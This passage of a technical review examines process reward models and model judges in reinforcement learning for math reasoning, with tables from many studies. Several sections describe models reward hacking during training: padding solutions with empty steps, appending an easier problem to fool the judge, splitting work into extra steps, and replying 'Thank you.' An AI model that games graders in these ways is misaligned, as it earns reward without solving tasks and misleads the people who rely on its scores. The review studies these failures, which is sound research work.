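| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle, answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Final answer changed, reasoning untouched | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

No judge reacted measurably to the changed number. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 became much stricter when the final answer contradicted the reasoning, and more lenient again when the wrong number appeared consistently. CoT-Pass@K sends only right answers to the judge, so the cases in the last two rows never occur in practice. They suggest that the two larger judges mostly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree, which does little to reveal a false step in the middle of a solution with a right answer.

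Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this, because the repeated checks miss the same flaws. Wen and colleagues argue that if errors are independent, requiring three approvals makes a flawed trace much less likely to get through. A judge that missed half of all flaws would then miss all three times in one case out of eight. But with Qwen3.6, all three verdicts were positive for 81.2 per cent of the unedited solutions and 81.0 per cent of those with a changed number.

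The edits were artificial, and a judge might reasonably treat one wrong digit in a trace of many thousands of tokens as a typing error. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed numbers. However, they also cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, in which frontier judges rated up to half of a set of solutions as flawless even though the solutions reached right answers through invalid reasoning.

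The critics' other objection is that the metric now adds little. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation and 4.1 points for newer small models. The difference is smaller partly because of the formula. When K equals the number of samples, a question gets full marks if the judge approves one solution, and the newer models typically had dozens of right answers to each question they solved. But the judge also approved a larger share of the newer models' right answers, 94.8 per cent compared with 61.6 per cent for the older models.

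Some of the remaining difference comes from judges running out of tokens before they give a verdict, which the metric counts as not approving the solution. On the same set of solutions from models that reason at length, the difference was 5.7 points with Gemma4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. Unfinished verdicts could account for up to 93 per cent of the difference measured with Gemma4.

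None of this overturns Wen and colleagues' comparison, which used a model from the older generation. Their judge does catch blatant errors. In one AIME problem about a rhombus, it flagged the base model's assumption that the figure was a square, even though the model's answer, 480, was correct. The gap between the base and trained models probably reflects a real difference in blatant errors. It is much weaker evidence about small errors, and part of the gap could come from how complete the reasoning looks.

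Other measurements of outcome-only training conflict. *FAPO* (2025) reports that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 per cent while accuracy rose. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), a model judge found derivation errors in 85 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's 80 responses before training and 47.5 per cent afterwards. The 3-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 95 to 61 per cent because it had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, which often left nothing to judge. The judge found no error-free derivations in that model's responses. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) inspected a random sample by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most right answers, but it gives no percentage.

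### Right answers without a derivation

A solution can also contain no false step and still fail to show why its answer is right. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term *solution hacking* for a correct solution that uses guessing, searching or recall in place of the step the question was meant to test. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that thallium made up 81 per cent of the mass, and stopped without calculating the figure for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent). Trying candidates would have been acceptable if the model had ruled out the alternatives.

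Three models (Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) vote on each solution without seeing the reference answer. If one of them wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as a shortcut. The researchers developed and tested the panel on 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates, and its verdicts matched the experts' 75.4 per cent of the time.

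The panel flagged 2.2 per cent of all solutions, right and wrong, on easy textbook problems, 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The share among right answers, which matters more here, was 8.2 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, 21.0 for GPT-5.5 and 23.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two harder tiers combined. GPT-4.1 had the highest share, 44.1 per cent, but the researchers included it as a weak reference, and it answered only a tenth of the questions correctly.

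An ordinary step checker is a poor substitute for this panel. When Ren and colleagues tried one, it passed 14.7 per cent of the shortcuts and flagged 53 per cent of the honest solutions for local slips. (The paper gives its precision as about 42 per cent, but these rates and the sample sizes imply about 60.)

The definition depends on what a question was meant to test, which is open to argument. In the paper's main mathematical example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, searched nearby and found them. Ren and colleagues call this a hack that only shows the candidate fits. But every whole number has just one prime factorisation, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer. The solution is valid, even if the question was meant to test more number theory.

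Ren and colleagues conjecture that models take shortcuts because of outcome reward, which makes guessing and checking better than giving up and gives the same reward for a right answer whether the model guessed or derived it. They have not tested this. A test would train the same model with and without a process reward and compare the shortcut rates. Their comparison of successive commercial models can't replace that test, because developers change many things between versions. The shortcut rate fell with each new GPT and Gemini model they tested, but among Claude Opus models it fell to 20.4 per cent with version 4.7 and then rose to 35.2 per cent with version 4.8.

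### How judge errors distort a comparison

Even a fairly good judge can mislead when flawed traces are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of flawed traces and wrongly flags 4 per cent of sound ones. If t is the true share of flawed traces, the judge will report

reading = 0.80 · t + 0.04 · (1 − t), so t = (reading − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04).

Readings of 8 per cent for one model and 6 per cent for another correspond to true rates of about 5.3 and 2.6 per cent. The first model's true rate is about twice the second's, though its reading is only a third higher. This assumes that the judge has the same false-alarm rate on both models' sound traces. The next table keeps the readings and the 80 per cent catch rate fixed and changes only the false-alarm rates.

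| False alarms, model 1 | False alarms, model 2 | True rate, model 1 | True rate, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 2% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 4% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 2% | 7.7% | 5.1% |

If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of the second model's sound traces instead of 4, the gap almost disappears. If it flags 5.5 per cent, the gap grows to more than four points. Changes of this size are realistic, since the three judges in Taşaltı and colleagues' audit failed to approve 7, 2 and 10 per cent of the unedited solutions, and each was most doubtful about the Turkish olympiad problems. A model trained against a similar judge may also learn to write traces that the judge rarely flags, without reasoning any more soundly.

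The correction also requires the model to reject flawed solutions much more often than sound ones. Qwen3.6 rejected 1.8 per cent of the solutions with a changed number and 2.2 per cent of the unedited ones, so no formula can correct its judgments for errors of that kind.

Error rates measured on one sample may not apply to another. On the expert-labelled solutions, Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Correcting Gemini's measured shortcut rate of 8.2 per cent for those errors gives −19 per cent, which is impossible. The expert-labelled sample contained unusually many borderline cases because the researchers had deliberately filled it with solutions that an earlier version of the detector had flagged.

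For that earlier version, they correct for the sampling. In physics, experts confirmed shortcuts in 54 per cent of the flagged solutions and found them in 17 per cent of the unflagged ones. The detector flagged about 13 per cent of all physics solutions from the three models in the sample, so the corrected rate is 0.54 × 13 + 0.17 × 87, or about 22 per cent. This supports the paper's claim that its overall figures are too low. The correction does not cover the shares among right answers, so it does not show whether those are too low as well.

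Chance adds further uncertainty. DeepMind's raters checked 200 traces per model. In samples of that size, readings of 8 and 6 per cent would be 16 and 12 traces. Even if the judge made no mistakes, a study would need about 1,300 traces per model for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

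## What happens when step scores are simply added to the outcome reward?

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add the PRM's score for every step to the outcome reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with Proximal Policy Optimization, GRPO's predecessor. Before training, the model's greedy responses were correct on 24.90 per cent of MATH problems. Training with the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.58 per cent. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent, less than half its starting level, after a single pass through the training questions.

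Adding an ORM's score instead made no difference (30.57 per cent). Gao and colleagues suggest that the ORM added no information because it only estimates whether the answer is correct, which the answer key already determines.

The PRM run failed because the model learned to write steps that scored well but did nothing to solve the problem. In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model writes the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", but does none of these things. The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. The response then continues with steps of a single word or an emoji, and its total reward is 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the response must have contained well over a hundred steps.

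This is less surprising given how the researchers labelled the PRM's training data. They sampled eight continuations of each step from a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. A step like "Find known numbers" does not stop a competent model from solving the problem. A stricter reader might not have marked it wrong either, since it contains no error.

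### Why padding pays

In this experiment a right answer was worth 5 and each step was worth its score, so a solution with K steps earned

R = 5·o + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K.

If a right answer is worth 5, a correct solution with ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 5 + 9 = 14. A wrong solution with forty steps that score 0.6 each earns 0 + 24 = 24. The wrong solution overtakes the correct one at its 24th step, and each further step widens the gap. Giving the outcome more weight only raises the number of steps needed. If a right answer were worth 50, the correct solution would earn 59, and the wrong one would need 99 steps to pass it. Only the maximum response length and the penalty for drifting from the reference model limit this padding.

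The PRM correctly gave the step "nothing" a low score of 0.13. When Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to choose between finished solutions, they multiplied the step scores, so a step like that would have cut a solution's score by 87 per cent. When step scores are added instead, the same step raises the total by 0.13. This is one way a PRM that selects solutions well can still train a model badly.

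Gao and colleagues also tried the normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, under which steps that score below average reduce the reward. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.66 per cent after two passes through the questions and 12.36 per cent after five. A model can still increase its reward by writing many steps of any kind that scores above average.

Two other common remedies, a length penalty and averaging over steps, failed a simpler test. The researchers padded a solution to a word problem in three ways, by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done", by repeating a middle step, or by repeating the last sentence. With a length penalty, the padded versions still earned more than the original. Dividing the total by the number of steps stopped the first two kinds of padding from raising the reward, but repeating the last sentence, "The answer is: 110", enough times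 still raised the average above that of the original solution.

### Clip and Delta

Their own repairs put a ceiling on what the steps can earn. **Clip** subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

s′ₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0).

If we set η to 0.8 for illustration, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.6 loses 0.2. The correct ten-step solution now earns 5 and the wrong forty-step one earns −8. Since no step can earn more than zero, extra steps cannot raise the total.

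**Delta** replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The last step gets no process reward, because the outcome reward covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For four steps that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because everything in between cancels:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁.

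The step rewards for a solution add up to between 0 and 1, regardless of its length. The later scores still matter, because the training algorithm credits each token only with rewards from its own step onward. The rewards from the second step onward are −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.6, the second step's own score. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the steps that follow it, so adding more steps earns no extra reward.

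With Delta, the model can still gain from an overrated step, though it gains less. Suppose it can write an empty step that scores 0.9 or a useful one that scores 0.6. The empty step has the higher expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 6 percentage points (0.3 divided by the outcome weight of 5). Delta limits the damage from such PRM errors, and raising the outcome weight reduces the damage further, which wasn't possible with the plain sum.

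### What the repairs gained

The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, for greedy responses and for randomly sampled ones.

| Reward | Greedy, % | Sampled, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome + PRM (after one pass) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome + PRM with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome + PRM with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
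| Outcome + PRM with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta together repair the damage. Compared with outcome reward alone, though, they add only 0.86 points of greedy accuracy, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues repeated that comparison on five stronger models:

| Model | Greedy, outcome only | Greedy, with steps | Sampled, outcome only | Sampled, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
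| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

For the three 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain is a negligible 0.07 points with greedy decoding and 1.3 points with sampling. Sampled accuracy improved on all six models, which is harder to attribute to chance than any single result. The step scores seem to have made the models' random samples a little more reliable without changing their most probable answers much. On GSM8K, the sampled gains for the 7-billion-parameter models were between zero and about half a point.

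The paper's appendix contradicts its description of these gains as consistent except in greedy accuracy on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the chance of at least one right answer in sixteen attempts fell from 83.40 to 83.22 per cent on MATH, and greedy accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K.

The methods also used different amounts of compute. To train the PRM, the researchers sampled sixteen solutions to each question and then eight continuations from every step of the solutions they kept, and the PRM had to score every rollout during training. The outcome-only runs got no extra samples to compensate. Giving them those samples could easily erase an advantage of a point or less.

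### Exploits that survive a ceiling

*ScalePRM* shows what can go wrong even when the process reward is bounded. Its PRMs read a whole solution, judge each step and then give a verdict on the answer. The paper uses them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, without an answer key. The "outcome" part of the reward is therefore the PRM's own verdict, which the model being trained can exploit as well as the step scores.

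In one set of runs, the reward was the verdict alone, with no rules about format. Within 50 to 100 updates, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to almost zero. The models had learned to answer the question and then append a different problem that they could solve. In one example, the question was how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The model answered 2.5 (the correct answer is 204), then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The PRM scored the response through to the end and gave it full marks. Training with an ORM also collapsed, but not until about update 400.

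This failure comes from a judge mistaking one problem for another, not from adding up step scores. Checking the response against an answer key would have given it zero. *ScalePRM* stopped this by giving no reward to any response that contained more than one answer or any text after the answer.

The researchers then brought the step judgments in directly:

r = 0.4 · (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 · (verdict).

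Since the step part of the reward is an average, a hundred empty steps can't earn 100 points. But the model found a slower way to raise the average, by splitting the same work into more steps. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The model solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, but the later one spent nine steps on work that the earlier one did in two.

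Splitting easy operations into more steps raises the reward because a rejected step then makes up a smaller share of the total. If the PRM accepts the answer but rejects one of 19 steps, the reward is 0.979; if it rejects one of 39, the reward is 0.990. GRPO can turn even this small gap into large advantages. Accuracy did not collapse as it had for Gao and colleagues, but this reward performed worst of the four that *ScalePRM* compared using its best PRM.

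Another of the four produced the opposite exploit. It gave each valid step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps, so that every fully valid solution would total 1 regardless of length. But it then normalised these rewards across all the steps in the group before adding them up. This subtracted the average step reward, μ, from every step, which penalised each additional step. A valid solution's total became (1 − K·μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the step rewards. With μ at 0.1, a ten-step solution receives 0 and a one-step solution receives 0.9/σ. The model learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags.

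### Weighted sums that stayed stable

Some studies from 2026 report that training on a weighted sum did not collapse. In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) trained models to solve problems with tools such as a Python interpreter. The reward was 0.7 times the outcome plus 0.3 times a process score. Trained with this reward, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 improved from 89.1 to 95.8 per cent on MATH-500 and from 43.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME.

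Unlike Gao and colleagues' process score, theirs is an average over parts of the solution, so its total is bounded. It also comes from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, which scores each part from 0 to 3 against a rubric written for that kind of task. Under the rubric for drawing a conclusion from bounds, for instance, a solution loses a point if it shows that a whole number is below 44.75 but never states that it is at most 44. An empty step would presumably earn little under such a rubric. When the same judge scored individual steps without rubrics, the trained model reached 92.3 and 51.7 per cent, which suggests that the rubrics mattered as much as the bound.

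The weight mattered a great deal too:

| Test | Untrained model | Process weight 0.1 | Process weight 0.3 | Process weight 0.5 | Process weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 33.0 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

At a weight of 0.7, the trained model was worse than the untrained one on all three tests. The peak at 0.3 is also suspiciously sharp. On tool use, a weight of 0.3 gained 18 points over the untrained model, while the neighbouring weights gained at most 3. Jiang and Ferraro compared the weights on the same tests they use for their headline results, which favours whichever weight happened to do well on those tests. They did not train a model on outcome reward alone, so the paper shows that a weighted sum can be stable and can improve a model, but not that it beats outcome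 reward.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains theoretically how large the outcome weight has to be. Suppose a model can either try to solve the problem, which earns the outcome weight w₁ with probability ρ, or write steps that reliably earn the process weight w₂. Solving has the higher expected reward if ρ·w₁ is greater than w₂, so the ratio w₁/w₂ has to exceed 1/ρ. In the paper's calculations for GRPO, the required ratio was about 1.1 when ρ was 0.9 and 3.9 when it was 0.3. A ratio that is high enough for easy questions may therefore be too low for hard ones. Jiang and Ferraro's results roughly fit this, with a ratio of 2.3 for their best weights and 0.4 for their worst. The calculation assumes that w₂ is fixed, and no ratio is high enough if the sum of step scores is unbounded.

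Adding step scores looks less helpful in a comparison that does include outcome reward alone. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a GRPO variant called DAPO and eight rollouts per question. One version added an average step score to each rollout's advantage, after lowering that average slightly where the scores fluctuated. Training remained stable, and this version beat outcome reward alone on three of six test sets and lost on the other three. For example, it scored 54.0 per cent against 48.8 on AMC 2023, but 67.8 against 68.4 on MATH-500.

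Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the problem to fluent wrong answers. In their example, a model must maximise a fraction in four positive variables. It assumes that all four are equal, reasons fluently from there, and gets ¾, though the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM scored this solution 0.736. To correct for this, they subtract the average score of the group's wrong answers (0.643 here) from each wrong answer's score, which leaves this one with a bonus of 0.093. Accuracy on MATH-500 then rose from 67.8 to 74.9 per cent.

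Subtracting the average only from wrong answers widens the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, so it also acts like a heavier outcome weight, and some of the gain may come from that. The paper argues that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the expected update unchanged, which would be true if the same amount were subtracted from every rollout. But its own results suggest that the difference matters. In runs with four rollouts per question, subtracting a common average from every rollout gave 63.8 per cent on MATH-500, and subtracting it only from wrong answers gave 74.1.

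Other work from 2026 also suggests that step credit for wrong answers is the weak point. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains models to judge responses, found that accuracy dropped substantially when it gave process reward for wrong outcomes as well as right ones, though the difference appeared only late in training. *VeriGate* found a fixed mix of process and outcome rewards less effective than switching between them. However, every weighted sum in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) improved on the untrained model, though that model had only half a billion parameters.

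A fixed weight can also seem to work at first and then fail. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video. Training with the hybrid reward showed no problems for about 30 updates, but then the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. By the end, 44.1 per cent of the rollouts were cut off before finishing, compared with 0.3 per cent with outcome reward alone. In a second run, the researchers reduced the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four kinds of task, this scored about the same as outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome reward alone. But the researchers chose that window after seeing when the fixed-weight run failed, so anyone using the method on a new task would first have to find out when the process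 reward stops being useful.

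## Does assigning step credit differently rescue the combination?

Clip and Delta stopped the sum of step scores from growing without limit, but accuracy stayed close to that of outcome reward alone. Later designs also keep the step scores in the reward, but they change which steps get credit or tie the scores to the final answer. Most avoid the immediate training collapse that a plain sum causes. They usually gain a few points over outcome reward alone, but the results that different papers report for outcome reward alone on the same model vary by more than that.

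### Crediting the weakest step

In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for most of the trouble with PRMs in training. When researchers use a PRM to choose between finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, does the same in training. If w is the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

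Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Suppose a solution has five steps and the third is wrong. The scores in this example are made up, and this kind of PRM can give negative scores.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

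When credit is the sum of the step scores, the good scores after the error in step 3 outweigh it, so even that step earns positive credit. When credit is the minimum score, the model can only improve its reward by fixing step 3. Twenty extra steps that score 0.9 would add 18 to the sum but leave the minimum unchanged.

Taking the minimum also discards information. Steps 1 and 2 are sound but are penalized as much as the error because they led up to it. A second, milder error in step 4 would add no penalty. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *PRPO* and add that the high scores are affected most.

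In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the rule. It multiplies each score by the weight e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T), with T = 0.1, and sums the results as usual. In the example, step 3 gets nearly all of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues show the difference between the sum and the minimum on a real rollout, in which the model is asked to rotate one complex number around another. It writes three planning steps and then six solution steps, several of which are wrong. The sum gives the planning steps +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and gives all six solution steps negative credit, so a model trained with the sum learns to plan rather than solve. The minimum gives every step negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

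### What PURE gained

The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of each model received only outcome reward, and another received only scores from a PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels. The hybrid received PRM scores on every problem and outcome reward on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Base model | Untrained | Outcome only | PRM only | PRM + 10% outcome |
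|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The hybrid's lead in the headline result, 53.3 against 48.3 per cent, comes almost entirely from one small test. On AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, the hybrid solved 33 and the outcome-only model 24, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. Over the other four tests, the hybrid leads by 0.6 points. The smaller gains on the other two models are more convincing, because without AMC the hybrid still leads by 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

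The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, and all of these figures come from the best one in each run. The methods also used different information, since the hybrid used far fewer answers than the outcome-only model but also used human judgments of steps through the PRM.

PURE also learned faster with a PRM, needing about 30 per cent as many updates to match the outcome-only model's accuracy on MATH-500. But a PRM adds compute to each update. Ding and colleagues timed a similar setup and found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM lengthened each update from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds and occupied as many GPUs as the training itself. At those rates, a run with 30 per cent of the updates would take about half the time on twice as many GPUs, so it would use about the same total GPU time.

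### Three exploits and a sudden collapse

With the sum, the model exploited the reward by planning without solving. Training collapsed at about update 25, even when the model also received outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. By update 80 its average score was around 30 per cent, well below the untrained model's.

Another exploit appeared when the researchers used the other rollouts' average reward per step as a baseline and subtracted it from each step. As in *ScalePRM*, this penalised extra steps, and the model learned to write its entire solution as a single step. Subtracting the baseline from each token instead, and scaling it by the maximum response length, removed the incentive.

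In the last exploit, models trained on PRM scores alone eventually answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it gives a harmless opening sentence a high score. Using the minimum makes this worse, since a response with only one harmless step has no weak step to lower its reward. This began at update 270 in the run the paper plots, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every PRM-only experiment. The PRM-only results in the table therefore depend on stopping training before the collapse, which is hard to judge without an answer key.

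Outcome reward on a tenth of the problems prevented this exploit, but training could still collapse. In one hybrid run on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers doubled the process reward. For the first 360 updates, the only long, highly repetitive responses were ones with wrong answers. At update 361, some of these repetitive responses contained the right answer. The checker accepted them, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data included no such text. Accuracy collapsed by update 365. The researchers tried giving these responses zero reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

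### Step rewards learned from final answers

PURE's PRM stays fixed while the model changes, so the model has time to find its blind spots. PRIME (2025), by Cui and colleagues, keeps retraining its reward model and needs no step labels to do so. Its reward model is a language model, and the reward for a token is

rₜ = log( π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ),

where π_φ is the probability that the reward model gives the token and π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it. These rewards add up to a score for the whole response. Training raises the total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and the step rewards come out of this as a by-product. For example, if the reward model finds three steps 2, 1.5 and 0.25 times as likely as the reference model does, their rewards are 0.69, 0.41 and −1.39. The total is −0.29, which corresponds to a 43 per cent chance that the answer is right.

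*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this reward model and found that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that labels steps by sampling continuations, brought no further improvement. That ablation doesn't show what retraining the reward model contributes. In PRIME, the reward model learns from the same batch of rollouts as the model it trains, according to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). If the reward model scores a wrong answer too highly, the checker marks the answer wrong and the reward model's next update lowers its score.

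Comparing PRIME with outcome reward is fairer than comparing PURE with it, because all of PRIME's labels come from the answer key. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared PRIME and outcome reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over six mathematics tests, PRIME averaged 44.5 per cent and outcome reward alone averaged 43.7. PRIME was 5 points better on MATH-500 and 9.2 points worse on Minerva.

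The implicit reward model also seems weak without retraining. Zhang, Shan and colleagues used frozen reward models to guide a step-by-step search on MATH-500. With 100 samples, the best accuracy was 52.6 per cent with the implicit reward model and 60.7 per cent with an ordinary ORM.

### Shifting step scores by the outcome

Ding and colleagues' method, PRPO, keeps a separate score for each part of a response and moves all of them up or down depending on the final answer. For a token in a part that scores s, the advantage is

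A = (s − 0.5) / 0.289 + (R − R̄),

where R is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and R̄ is the group's average. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

If half of the rollouts in a group are right, a step that scores 0.9 gets +2.38 in a right answer and +0.38 in a wrong one, while a step that scores 0.3 gets +0.31 in a right answer and −1.69 in a wrong one. Training can therefore reinforce a good step in a failed solution. But if only one of eight rollouts is right, the outcome reward subtracts only 0.25 from each step in a wrong answer, so a step there that scores 0.9 gets +1.13. On hard questions, the PRM's scores outweigh the outcome reward, and training makes any step the PRM overrates more common.

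The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with four worked examples | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Outcome only | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome + average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO + average step score | 66.0 | 70.6 |

PRPO solved 16 more problems than outcome reward on the smaller model and 11 more on the larger one. But adding the average step score to the outcome reward, a weighted sum that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) also uses as a baseline, came within 2 problems of PRPO on the smaller model and 5 on the larger one. More elaborate credit assignment therefore added little on this test.

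How step credit was assigned mattered more when the larger model had many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, the researchers measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 attempts. The average across those five settings was 53.3 per cent with outcome reward, 38.0 with the average step score, 56.7 with PRPO and 57.3 with PURE. The exam has only 30 problems, and the outcome-only model solved fewer of them in 64 attempts than in 32. The small differences therefore mean little, but the 15-point deficit with the average step score is harder to dismiss.

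PRPO is also fragile. It divides a response at up to five places where the model was least certain about the next token. When the researchers divided responses into equal parts instead, accuracy on the smaller model fell to 29.8 per cent, and with random divisions it fell to 2.4 per cent, far below the untrained model. They suggest that these parts mix right and wrong steps, so every score rewards or punishes something it shouldn't. They also tried normalising the step scores by the rollouts' own mean and spread, as GRPO does. Accuracy reached 64.0 per cent, then dropped to almost zero from the sixth pass through the data. The paper's results table lists only the 64.0 for this version and doesn't show the later collapse.

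The baseline has problems too. Ding and colleagues stopped outcome-only training on the smaller model after two passes but continued PRPO for eight. Unlike PURE's, their "outcome" reward also includes a penalty for responses of more than 1,024 tokens, equal to the length divided by 1,024. If the formula is applied as written, a right answer of 2,000 tokens receives 1 − 1.95 = −0.95, barely more than a short wrong one.

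### Removing the bonus for wrong answers

PROGRS, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method of subtracting the average score of the group's wrong answers, deals with the hard-question problem directly. Its advantage is

A = A_outcome + λ·s̃,

where s̃ is the process score for a right answer and the score minus that average for a wrong one. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right, λ is 1, and wrong answers score 0.643 on average, as in the paper's example. The outcome advantage of each wrong answer is −0.38. If the method added the raw score, the average wrong answer would end up at +0.27, and training would reinforce it. With the subtraction, it stays at −0.38.

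Wrong answers also can't get higher advantages than right ones in the same group unless λ is large. The outcome advantages of right and wrong answers differ by at least 2, because the standard deviation of a set of zeros and ones is at most 0.5. The process scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't reverse that difference if λ is 2 or less. A wrong answer with an unusually high process score can still get a positive advantage, and if every rollout is wrong, training reinforces those with above-average scores.

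On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PROGRS with eight rollouts averaged 35.6 per cent over six tests. Outcome reward alone averaged 30.7 per cent with eight rollouts and 31.5 with sixteen. The paper acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the compute used for scoring. The PRM has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the model being trained. Part of the gain comes from the penalty for fluctuating scores, without which accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9 to 71.8 per cent.

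PROGRS had mixed results on a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored higher than an outcome-only baseline on MATH-500 (81.5 against 77.3 per cent), Minerva and OlympiadBench, but lower on both AIME exams and on AMC 2023, where it trailed by 9 points.

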